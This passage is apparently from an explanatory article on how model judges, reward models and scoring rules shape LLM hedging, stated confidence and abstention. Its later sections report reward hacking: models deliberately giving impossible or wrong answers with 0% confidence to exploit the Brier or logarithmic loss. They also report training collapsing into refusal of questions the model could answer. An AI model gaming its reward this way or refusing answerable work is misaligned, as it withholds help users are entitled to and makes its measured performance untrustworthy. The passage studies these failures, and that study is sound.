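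Some of the drop may be reasonable. The expressions of doubt included phrases such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could take for an abstention. Expressions of doubt could also change which of two answers a judge chose. As the judge, Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's answers over a weaker model's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added doubt to GPT-4o's answers. On a leaderboard that ranks models by such comparisons, a model that honestly expresses doubt could lose to a worse one.

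All five judges are now old, and newer ones may do better. The evidence from 2026 is indirect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) still lists the penalty for uncertainty among the known biases of model judges, but it relies on the earlier research for this. Its own experiments test judges that can use tools to check facts. In one, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but marked the run as a failure after reading a false warning attributed to an expert. A false warning is not a hedge, but the case suggests that surrounding text can change a judge's verdict even when the judge has checked the facts.

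Clear grading rules probably help. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with separate written rules for each type of question agreed with a human annotator in at least 98% of cases. That check covered ordinary responses, not ones with added doubt, so it doesn't show whether written rules remove the bias. In the 2024 study, changing the prompt reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

### Reward models and the push towards confidence

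The kind of bias that distorts a judge's rankings can change how a language model writes if it occurs in a *reward model*. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses so that it predicts which response they prefer, then use it to score responses during reinforcement learning. If the reward model gives "I think it was 24 June 1896" a lower score than "It was 24 June 1896", training will gradually remove the "I think", whether or not the date is right.

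Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found such a bias in an open reward model from OpenAssistant. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty scored 0.82, and those expressing doubt scored −1.86. None of the replies named a city, so the scores reflect wording alone.

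The preference data for this reward model showed the same pattern, but weaker. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so the raters preferred plain statements that expressed neither. The raters' judgement may be part of the problem, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text.

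*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a related bias towards high numerical confidence. The researchers attached high and low confidence scores at random to otherwise identical responses, and reward models consistently rated the high-confidence versions better, even for responses that people had rejected.

Newer reward models have the bias too. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used and the one at the top of a leading benchmark for reward models. They began by setting out how a good reward model should rank four responses to the same question:

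1. a correct answer stated plainly
2. the correct answer with an expression of doubt
3. a wrong answer with an expression of doubt
4. the wrong answer stated plainly

It is therefore reasonable for a reward model to score a hedged correct answer slightly below a plain one, because the plain one serves readers better. But it should not score a plain wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. All five reward models did this when the hedge was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this phrase to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

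Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on doubtful and plain versions of the same answers, identified the direction in which the two differed, and removed it before the model computed its score. The corrected models still preferred plain statements on questions where they could already pick out the right answer, and preferred doubtful ones where they couldn't, which is close to the ideal. But *Reward Bias Substitution* says in its subtitle that fixing a single bias can "redirect optimization pressure" elsewhere. Fein and colleagues tested only the scoring and did not test language models trained with it.

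*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and model judges have miscalibration rates above 50% for vagueness, so their preferences are a poor guide to whether a vague answer would satisfy people.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models before and after training fits this account. Base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often. The Tülu 3 models discussed earlier fit less well, since preference training tended to make them abstain more on unanswerable questions. Both results are possible if raters dislike "I'm not sure" in front of a correct answer but appreciate a model that points out a missing detail.

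### Long answers that leave out the doubtful parts

In a long answer, a model can hedge without expressing doubt by leaving out low-confidence claims. Graders usually split long answers into separate claims and check each one. The share of claims that are true, called *claim precision*, tends to rise as a model makes fewer claims, because it can keep the highest-confidence ones.

Suppose one biography of Racim makes 5 claims, all true, and another makes 20, of which 18 are true. The first has a precision of 100% and the second 90%, but most readers would learn more from the second. Training on precision alone can therefore shorten answers, but there is also pressure to lengthen them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, a report on HalluHard, notes that models that reasoned for longer wrote more detailed answers, which made more claims and so left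 more room for error. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weak judges may mark very long wrong responses as correct, which would teach a model to pad its answers.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced F1@K, a measure that gives credit for coverage. K is the number of true claims that a full answer should contain. *Recall* is the number of true claims in the answer divided by K, capped at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

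| Measure | 5 of 5 claims true | 18 of 20 claims true |
|---|---|---|
| Claim precision | 100% | 90% |
| F1@K, K = 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| F1@K, K = 20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| True claims minus false ones (L = 1) | 5 | 16 |
| True claims minus 9 × false ones (L = 9) | 5 | 0 |

The short biography is better only if five claims are enough or false claims are very harmful. With a penalty for each false claim, the two biographies tie when L is 6.5.

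F1@K, however, encourages guessing. When an answer has at most K true claims, its score equals 2 × (true claims) / (all claims + K). Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. For the five-claim biography with K = 20, that threshold is only 20%. For the longer biography, it is 45%.

SimpleQA's *F-score*, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones, has the same flaw. Wei and colleagues warn that a model always gains by answering when it is at least 50% sure. The algebra for F1@K also applies here and gives a lower threshold, again half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on SimpleQA Verified, 55.6%, and could have raised it by answering any skipped question it had more than about a 28% chance of getting right. Wei and colleagues mention scoring with a fixed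 penalty for wrong answers as a way to avoid this flaw.

Neither precision nor F1@K measures whether an answer contains the fact the user wanted. A biography with 20 true claims and no date of birth would get full marks with K = 20, even if the user had asked only when Racim was born. Grading of short answers can have a similar gap. When a question has several right answers, the judge in *Why Don't You Know?* marks a response correct if every item in it is right, even if it names only one. A model graded this way has the best chance of being marked correct if it names only the item it is most sure of.

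### When a hedge tells the reader something

A hedge is informative if it varies with the chance of being right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. If it says "I think" every time, a reader can't use the phrase to judge which answers are more likely to be right. If it instead hedges on 40 answers, 10 of them right, and states the other 60 plainly, 50 of them right, the reader can trust the plain answers and look up the rest. Suppose she gains one point for each right answer she relies on and loses one for each wrong one. She would score 20 points by trusting every answer and 40 by trusting only the plain ones. If the model had placed its 40 hedges at random, she would score about 12 by trusting only the plain answers, so she would do better to ignore the hedges.

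Zhou and colleagues ran nearly this experiment with people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a hard question about a capital city and an answer from an assistant called Marvin. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look it up. When Marvin expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Those participants chose correctly in 76% of the rounds with misleading cues and 86% of the later rounds, even though Marvin's cues were reliable again by then. When Marvin was instead too doubtful about five right answers, participants recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that false confidence harms people's later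 choices more than needless doubt does.

Participants also relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as they relied on expressions of certainty. Readers therefore take an answer without "I think" as a confident one.

Real models' hedges were much less reliable than Marvin's. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty when answering multiple-choice questions. The models were right in 53% of the answers where they expressed certainty and 32% of those where they expressed doubt. The hedges therefore carried some information, but almost half of the confident answers were wrong.

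A hedge that doesn't vary with what the model knows only protects the model. One of SimpleQA's examples of an incorrect response names the wrong child and then adds that the model may not have the most current information. A model could add that caveat to every answer. Vague answers can have the same problem. "The 19th century" is a safe reply to the question about Racim, but if a model would give the century either way, a reader can't tell from it whether the model knows the day.

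SimpleQA's instructions don't reward a model for hedging informatively. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* uses them to compute a binary training reward, under which a model scores the same whether it says "I think" always, never or at random. To reward informative hedges, a grader would have to score the four responses in Fein and colleagues' order. For example, a plain answer could score 1 if right and −1 if wrong, a hedged answer 0.7 if right and −0.3 if wrong, and an abstention 0. If p is the chance of being right, a plain answer has an expected score of 2p − 1 and a hedged one p − 0.3. The model would then maximize its expected score by abstaining when p is below 0.3, hedging when it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and answering plainly when it is above 0.7.

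The grader would still have to decide which phrases count as hedges. Zhou and colleagues found that people disagreed widely about whether to rely on expressions that fall between certainty and doubt. "I'm fairly sure" could mean 60% or 90% confidence, and this rule calls for a hedge at 60% and a plain answer at 90%.

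## Asking for an answer together with a probability

A model can always give its best answer and state separately how likely that answer is to be right, as in "24 June 1896, 60%", so it doesn't have to choose between answering and abstaining. A probability is also more precise than a phrase like "I'm fairly sure". Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, the model could name a date and add "0.3%", and readers would know the date was a guess.

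The grader still marks the answer right or wrong, but it also needs a rule for scoring the probability. If that rule doesn't favour stating the model's actual confidence, training will teach the model to state whatever probability scores best instead.

### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. The rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Its loss is (q − outcome)², where q is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

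Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that says "70%" loses 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, or 0.21 on average. If it says "90%", it loses 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.25. Saying "50%" also loses 0.25. In general, if p is the true chance of being right, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

For a given answer, the model can change only the second part, which is zero when q equals p.

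Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the absolute difference between q and the outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 70%, but only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Training with that rule would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

### Why scoring the probability alone rewards wrong answers

In training, a model can learn to change its answers as well as its probabilities. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p honestly, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p). This is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. A model that doesn't know when Mohammed Racim was born could therefore get a perfect score by giving an impossible date, such as 30 February, with a probability of 0%.

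Models do learn this trick. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four sets of questions. When the Brier score was the only reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. On the easy problems in one maths set, the model got 95% right after training on correctness alone and 0.03% after training on the Brier score alone. They also report that a model trained with a faulty reward sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

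### One point for being right, minus the Brier loss

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this problem by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier loss from the result. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². "24 June 1896, 60%" earns 0.84 if the date is right and −0.36 if it is wrong. The expected reward is the chance of being right minus the expected Brier loss:

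p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. "30 February, 0%" earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for any answer that has some chance of being right and is stated with q = p.

This reward is closely related to the error penalties discussed earlier. Tan and colleagues prove that a family of such rewards is equivalent to averaging scores over confidence thresholds. Suppose the model states its probability, and the grader then draws a threshold t at random. If the stated probability is above t, the grader scores the answer with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for being wrong. Otherwise it treats the answer as an abstention. If the probability of drawing t is proportional to 1 − t, which favours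 low thresholds, the average score is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training with this reward therefore prepares a model for every threshold, much as behavioural calibration requires.

If the Brier loss has too much weight, a model can score better on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer. For example, if the loss has twice the weight of the reward for correctness, an honest report has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below 0.5, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 earns 0.

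### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

Another proper scoring rule, the *logarithmic score*, has a loss of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This loss has no upper limit. A right answer labelled "1%" would lose 4.6 points, far more than the one point it earns for being right.

The table shows the expected reward for a model that reports its chances honestly.

| Chance of being right (p) | Correctness only | Brier loss only | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness minus logarithmic loss |
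|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

In the last column, a model with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.23 for its best answer and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected score whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below about 65%.

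Tan and colleagues found that training sometimes leads a model to exploit this. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems, their small Qwen model got 39% to 53% right, depending on difficulty, after training on correctness alone. When the logarithmic loss or a double Brier loss was subtracted from the reward, it got almost none right.

On another set, a reading test with some of the necessary paragraphs missing, the double Brier loss reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The model gave up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right, as the formula predicts. But on a third set, BigMath, the double loss made almost no difference, even though the model got only about 32% of the hard problems right. Training therefore doesn't always teach a model to use the loophole, and Tan and colleagues don't establish when it will.

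A smaller logarithmic loss is safer. Accuracy stayed normal when the team multiplied the loss by about 0.19. The ordinary Brier version also kept accuracy within about two percentage points of the level reached by training on correctness alone, at every difficulty level.

### Results with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA and on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The team removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. In each response, the model worked through the problem, gave its answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and stated a probability.

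The table uses the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, the team sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and measured the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.03 means an average gap of three percentage points.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calibration error |
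|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Trained on correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. However, a model can have a low calibration error without giving useful numbers, like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. Damani and colleagues also measured how often a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. On HotpotQA, this *ranking score* was 50% after training on correctness alone and 69% with the combined reward.

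The model trained on HotpotQA also had a lower calibration error on six unfamiliar sets of questions, at 0.21 compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone, but an average gap of 21 percentage points is still large.

The reward accounted for most of the improvement. Asking the correctness-trained model to discuss its doubts before stating a probability reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained to judge the answers had an error of 0.07. On maths, it had the same calibration error as the model trained with the combined reward and a better ranking score, 78% against 67%. But using a separate judge requires training and running two models.

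### Training the probability and leaving the answer alone

Training can't encourage deliberately wrong answers if the reward has no influence on the choice of answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, then held that answer fixed and trained only the confidence statement. This let them use the logarithmic score on its own, although Tan and colleagues found that the same score destroyed accuracy when it also influenced the answers.

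The main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trivia questions. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The ranking score rose from 59% to 86%. The improvement in calibration carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but not to common-sense questions, where it stayed at about 0.29. All the models tested had between 3 and 9 billion parameters.

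This method is safe because it isn't meant to improve the answers, so a developer has to do that separately. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model's answers and confidence at the same time, but with separate rewards. The correctness reward affected only the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward affected only the confidence statement. They argue that a combined reward pushes an overconfident model's confidence both up and down, because changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence too, while the calibration term lowers it.

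In their tests on Qwen3-8B, the combined reward reduced accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 40.0% to 32.8%, while separate rewards raised it to 41.6%. The AIME result is limited evidence against the combined reward, because the exam has only 30 problems and average accuracy across five maths tests fell by just 0.9 points, from 57.4% to 56.5%. Ma and colleagues also scored confidence by its absolute difference from a target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. The target was partly the share of right answers across several attempts at the same question, which may have limited the pressure to exaggerate.

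### Why models rarely try low probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from responses it produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three recent open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. A model that almost never states a confidence of 20% is rarely rewarded for doing so. After training with the combined reward, Qwen3-8B still tended to avoid low numbers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

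Wang and colleagues added supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's score, which was 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 30% of the responses to a question were right, each right one got a target of 65% and each wrong one 15%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of responses at every target level, but trained it to imitate the reasoning only in the right ones.

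The next table gives averages over eight maths tests and eight tests of other kinds.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| The same, after the supervised stage | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 |
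| Logarithmic score on confidence only | 65.6% | 0.17 | 43.7% | 0.24 |
| The same, after the supervised stage | 67.6% | 0.14 | 45.6% | 0.19 |

The fourth row is the *Rewarding Doubt* method, applied to a model already trained on correctness. The supervised stage improved calibration and ranking for all five methods the team tested, including the one with separate rewards. The combined reward didn't lower average accuracy here, so the drop that Ma and colleagues reported may depend on the tests and training set-up.

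These results are stronger than the original ones because they cover more tests and use a better starting model, but an 8-billion-parameter model is still small. Newer work still builds on the combined reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning process as well as in its answer.

### What the reward pays for more work

More work on a question can raise p, the chance of being right, and the scoring rule affects how many points that adds. Under plain accuracy scoring, raising p by 0.2 always adds 0.2 points to the expected score. Under the combined reward with honest reports, the expected score is p², so the gain depends on the starting point. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08 points, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32.

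A right answer earns 2q more points than a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. The difference is only 0.2 points at 10% confidence but 1.8 points at 90%. The combined reward therefore gives models less incentive than accuracy scoring does to make partial progress on hard questions, and more incentive to check an answer that is already probably right.

Work that settles a question completely always earns more than it would under accuracy scoring. If a model has a 30% chance of correctly guessing how many times D occurs in DEEPSEEK, spelling out the word raises that probability to 1 and adds 0.91 points to its expected score, compared with 0.7 under accuracy scoring. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only a little, but under an error penalty of 3 it would add nothing, because the model should abstain at both probabilities.

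Ma and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Compared with training on correctness alone, the combined reward gave higher accuracy on the three maths tests where the model got more than half the problems right, and lower accuracy on the two AIME tests, where it got fewer than half right. But the AIME tests have few problems, and Tan and colleagues' results by difficulty level show the same effect only weakly, if at all.

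None of these studies measured effort directly. In Damani and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, responses averaged 249 tokens with the combined reward and 92 with the correctness reward. Most of the extra length was discussion of doubts. Without it, the average fell to 113 tokens and accuracy barely changed, so the extra length isn't evidence that the model worked harder on the problem.

### Turning a probability into a decision

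Users don't have to see a percentage in every sentence, which would be tiresome. A program could hide the number when it is high and show a warning when it is low. A model can also learn to express its confidence in words. Wang and colleagues used the combined reward to train Qwen3-8B to describe its confidence as low, medium or high. Its ranking score on maths was 74%, compared with 82% when it used percentages, so the labels were still informative but less precise.

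Questions without an answer are harder to fit into this scheme. A model could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or speculate with confidence near 0%. Tan and colleagues leave open which response it should learn to give.

Someone also has to decide whether 60% is high enough to act on. This can be an advantage, because the programmer and the pharmacist from the earlier example can apply their own thresholds to the same answer. If the model had abstained, the programmer would have had nothing to test. But a threshold can't make up for inaccurate probabilities. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, applying the correct threshold to stated confidence raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam. With penalties of 10 or more, though, none of the ten models scored above zero, which they would have got by always abstaining. The researchers had not trained these models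 with a proper scoring rule, so more accurate probabilities might lead to higher scores.

A model's stated probability may also fail to match its behaviour. In the same high-penalty tests, the models' decisions to answer or abstain agreed with their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models it tested, even after accounting for the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines mismatches such as giving an event a 60% chance but refusing a bet on it at 2:1 odds, and finds far fewer of them in the most capable models.

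Stated probabilities can also contradict one another. A set of bets that exploits such contradictions to guarantee a profit is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that forecasts about share prices by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b allowed an average profit of about 0.2% of the money staked. This inconsistency is small, but larger than rounding could explain.

If a separate program decides which answers to show, it does little harm when a model's behaviour doesn't match the probabilities it states. But a model that decides whether to search again or stop has to act on its own uncertainty, and rewarding accurate probabilities doesn't directly train this.

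## When abstaining becomes a way to avoid the work

A model can often raise its chance of being right by searching, calculating or checking before it answers, but this takes time and tokens, while saying "I don't know" takes almost none. A scoring rule therefore also affects how much a model gains by working on a question.

### What work earns under an error penalty

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right if it answers immediately and a chance r if it works on the question first. It scores 1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Its best expected score is the higher of 0.1 − 0.9L and 0 without work, and the higher of r − L(1 − r) and 0 with work. The difference between the two is how much the work raises the expected score, before subtracting anything for the effort.

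| Error penalty (L) | Best score without work | Gain from work when r = 0.7 | Gain from work when r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

When work makes a correct answer nearly certain, a penalty L of 1 rewards work slightly more than binary grading does, because a quick guess no longer earns anything. The same is true of any penalty below 0.1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.95 and 1/3 when r is 0.7. Larger penalties reward work less than binary grading does, and the reason to work disappears once L reaches r/(1 − r), which is 19 when r is 0.95 and about 2.3 when r is 0.7.

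The model should do the work only when the gain is larger than the effort, measured in points. If the effort is equivalent to 0.6 points and r is 0.95, the model should do the work at penalties of 0, 1 and 3 but abstain immediately at a penalty of 9.

The zeros in the table assume that the model can't tell afterwards whether its work succeeded. High penalties mainly discourage work that leaves the model unsure of its answer. Suppose instead that 70% of the time the model reaches an answer it can verify, and otherwise it reaches a dead end it can recognize, as a programmer might when testing a fix. It can then answer in the first case and abstain in the second, so the work earns 0.7 points on average, even at a penalty of 9.

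### Why credit for abstaining can discourage work

Giving a credit of t for abstaining leads to the same decisions about when to answer as deducting t/(1 − t) for errors. But the two schemes are no longer equivalent if working out an answer takes effort.

If an abstention earns 0.9 points, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The threshold is the same if a wrong answer loses 9 points and an abstention earns 0. Under the first rule, a model that abstains without doing any work gets 0.9 points. If it works and has a 95% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.95. The work therefore adds 0.05 points, compared with 0.50 under the penalty. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, the model should work under the penalty and abstain immediately when abstaining earns 0.9.

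Changing from the penalty to the credit multiplies every difference in score by 1 − t, but the work takes just as much effort. The choice of scheme therefore matters more at higher thresholds. The gain from doing the work falls from 0.90 to 0.45 at a threshold of 50%, and from 0.80 to 0.20 at 75%.

In training, multiplying all the rewards by 0.1 sometimes has no effect, because some algorithms divide rewards by how widely they vary among responses to the same question. The two schemes still differ if the reward includes a term that doesn't shrink with the scores, such as a fixed deduction per token.

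*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) deliberately rewards abstaining to save effort. The model can stop reasoning at any point and trigger a fallback, which may be a refusal or a handover to another system. Stopping earns a fixed reward of up to 1 point, which developers adjust to control how often the model abstains. A high reward makes sense if a stronger system takes over the question, but if the user just gets a refusal, it encourages the model to give up.

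### What effort costs a language model

A language model doesn't get tired, so anything that discourages effort has to come from how developers train or run it. The most direct example is a length penalty, which deducts points for each token to save computing. If the penalty is 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, a 5,000-token solution loses 0.5 points. At an error penalty of 9, that would cancel the entire gain from a solution that is almost certainly right.

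A limit on length can have a similar effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a small model on logic puzzles, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. A response that hit the limit lost 1.5 times as many points as a wrong answer. Before training, the model hit the limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. With an error penalty of 10, each of those attempts would have lost 15 points, while "I don't know" lost none.

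Refusals are also easier to learn than solutions, because a model can refuse every question in the same few words but needs a different method to solve each kind of problem. Since the model uses the same weights for all questions, training it to refuse hard ones can make it refuse easier ones it could answer, even if nothing in the reward favours short responses.

### How training can collapse into abstention

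Suppose a model answers 20% of a certain kind of question correctly, gaining 1 point for each right answer and losing 1 point for each wrong one. Its expected score for answering is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, teaches the model to abstain on such questions by sampling several responses to the same question and comparing each one's reward with the group's average.

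If a group of eight responses contains one right answer (+1), four wrong answers (−1) and three abstentions (0), the average reward is −0.375. The right answer is 1.375 above the average, each abstention is 0.375 above it and each wrong answer is 0.625 below it. Training therefore makes both the right answer and the abstentions more likely. But the five answers averaged −0.6, which is worse than abstaining, so the overall effect is to make the model answer less often.

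The model then has fewer chances to find right answers. If it abstains 90% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight responses contain a right answer, and at 99% fewer than 2% do. When all eight responses are abstentions, they get the same reward, so none is above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. At 99% abstention, this happens in 92% of groups.

At 20% accuracy, abstaining is the right decision, but it can stop the model from improving. Under binary grading, the right answer would have been the only response in the example with an above-average reward. Further training might have raised the model's accuracy to 70%, at which point answering would earn a higher average reward than abstaining, even with a penalty of 1. If the penalty applies from the start, the model may never reach that accuracy.

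Many developers add an anchor, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why this may not prevent the collapse. If P is the probability of answering, the effects of the reward and the anchor are both multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but about 0.0001 when P is 0.0001. The anchor therefore has little effect once the model has almost stopped answering. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady progress.

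Their proof applies only if answering every question would lose points on average, abstaining is a separate choice from answering, and the model uses shared parameters to make that choice for different questions. If each question had its own parameters and the anchor were weak, the model would learn to answer the questions it gets right. With shared parameters, learning to abstain on questions it gets wrong can also make it abstain on those it gets right.

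Dividing rewards by their spread can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. If only one response in a group of eight answers the question, its adjusted reward is about +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. A model trained this way can keep abstaining when its chance of being right is below 50%, yet learn to answer when that chance is between 50% and the intended threshold. Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, as some developers do, doesn't change the average update per sampled response.

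### A collapse on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions that it usually got right and ones that it usually got wrong. They chose the mixture so that answering every question would lose points. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one committing it to answer and the other to refuse.

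The researchers measured the effect on 500 other questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to below 1%. The researchers then forced the model to answer, sampling 256 responses to each question, and 94% to 97% were right, so the model had stopped answering without losing the ability to answer correctly. All three training runs gave this result.

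In a comparison run, the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left the rest of the training unchanged. The model kept answering the easy questions, so the hard ones had caused the collapse.

A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, then recovered and ended with an average answering probability of 65% on the questions it could answer. The researchers ran this test only once, so it's unclear how often a model would recover.

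This is strong evidence that an error penalty can cause severe over-abstention, but the team designed the mixture to trigger it. They also used one family of models and restricted the first token, whereas a normal model can start reasoning before it decides to abstain. Refusing saved the model very little work, since trivia answers are only a few words long, and the collapse came instead from the influence of hard questions on easy ones.

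### TruthRL and a penalty of 1

Other experiments have used penalties without such a collapse. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on factual questions with a *ternary reward*: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that treated abstentions as wrong. The table gives the average shares of right and wrong answers on four benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents to help the model, and the remaining responses are abstentions.

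| Model | Before training: right / wrong | Binary reward: right / wrong | Ternary reward: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |

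The ternary reward greatly reduced errors, but the models also gave 6 to 10 percentage points fewer right answers than with the binary reward. Most of the abstentions were probably justified rather than evasive, because with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it has at least a 50% chance of being right. For Llama with documents, right answers fell by 7.8 points and wrong ones by 28.9. If its other answers were the same in both versions, the ones it withheld would have been right only 21% of the time. The same calculation gives 12% to 22% for the other rows.

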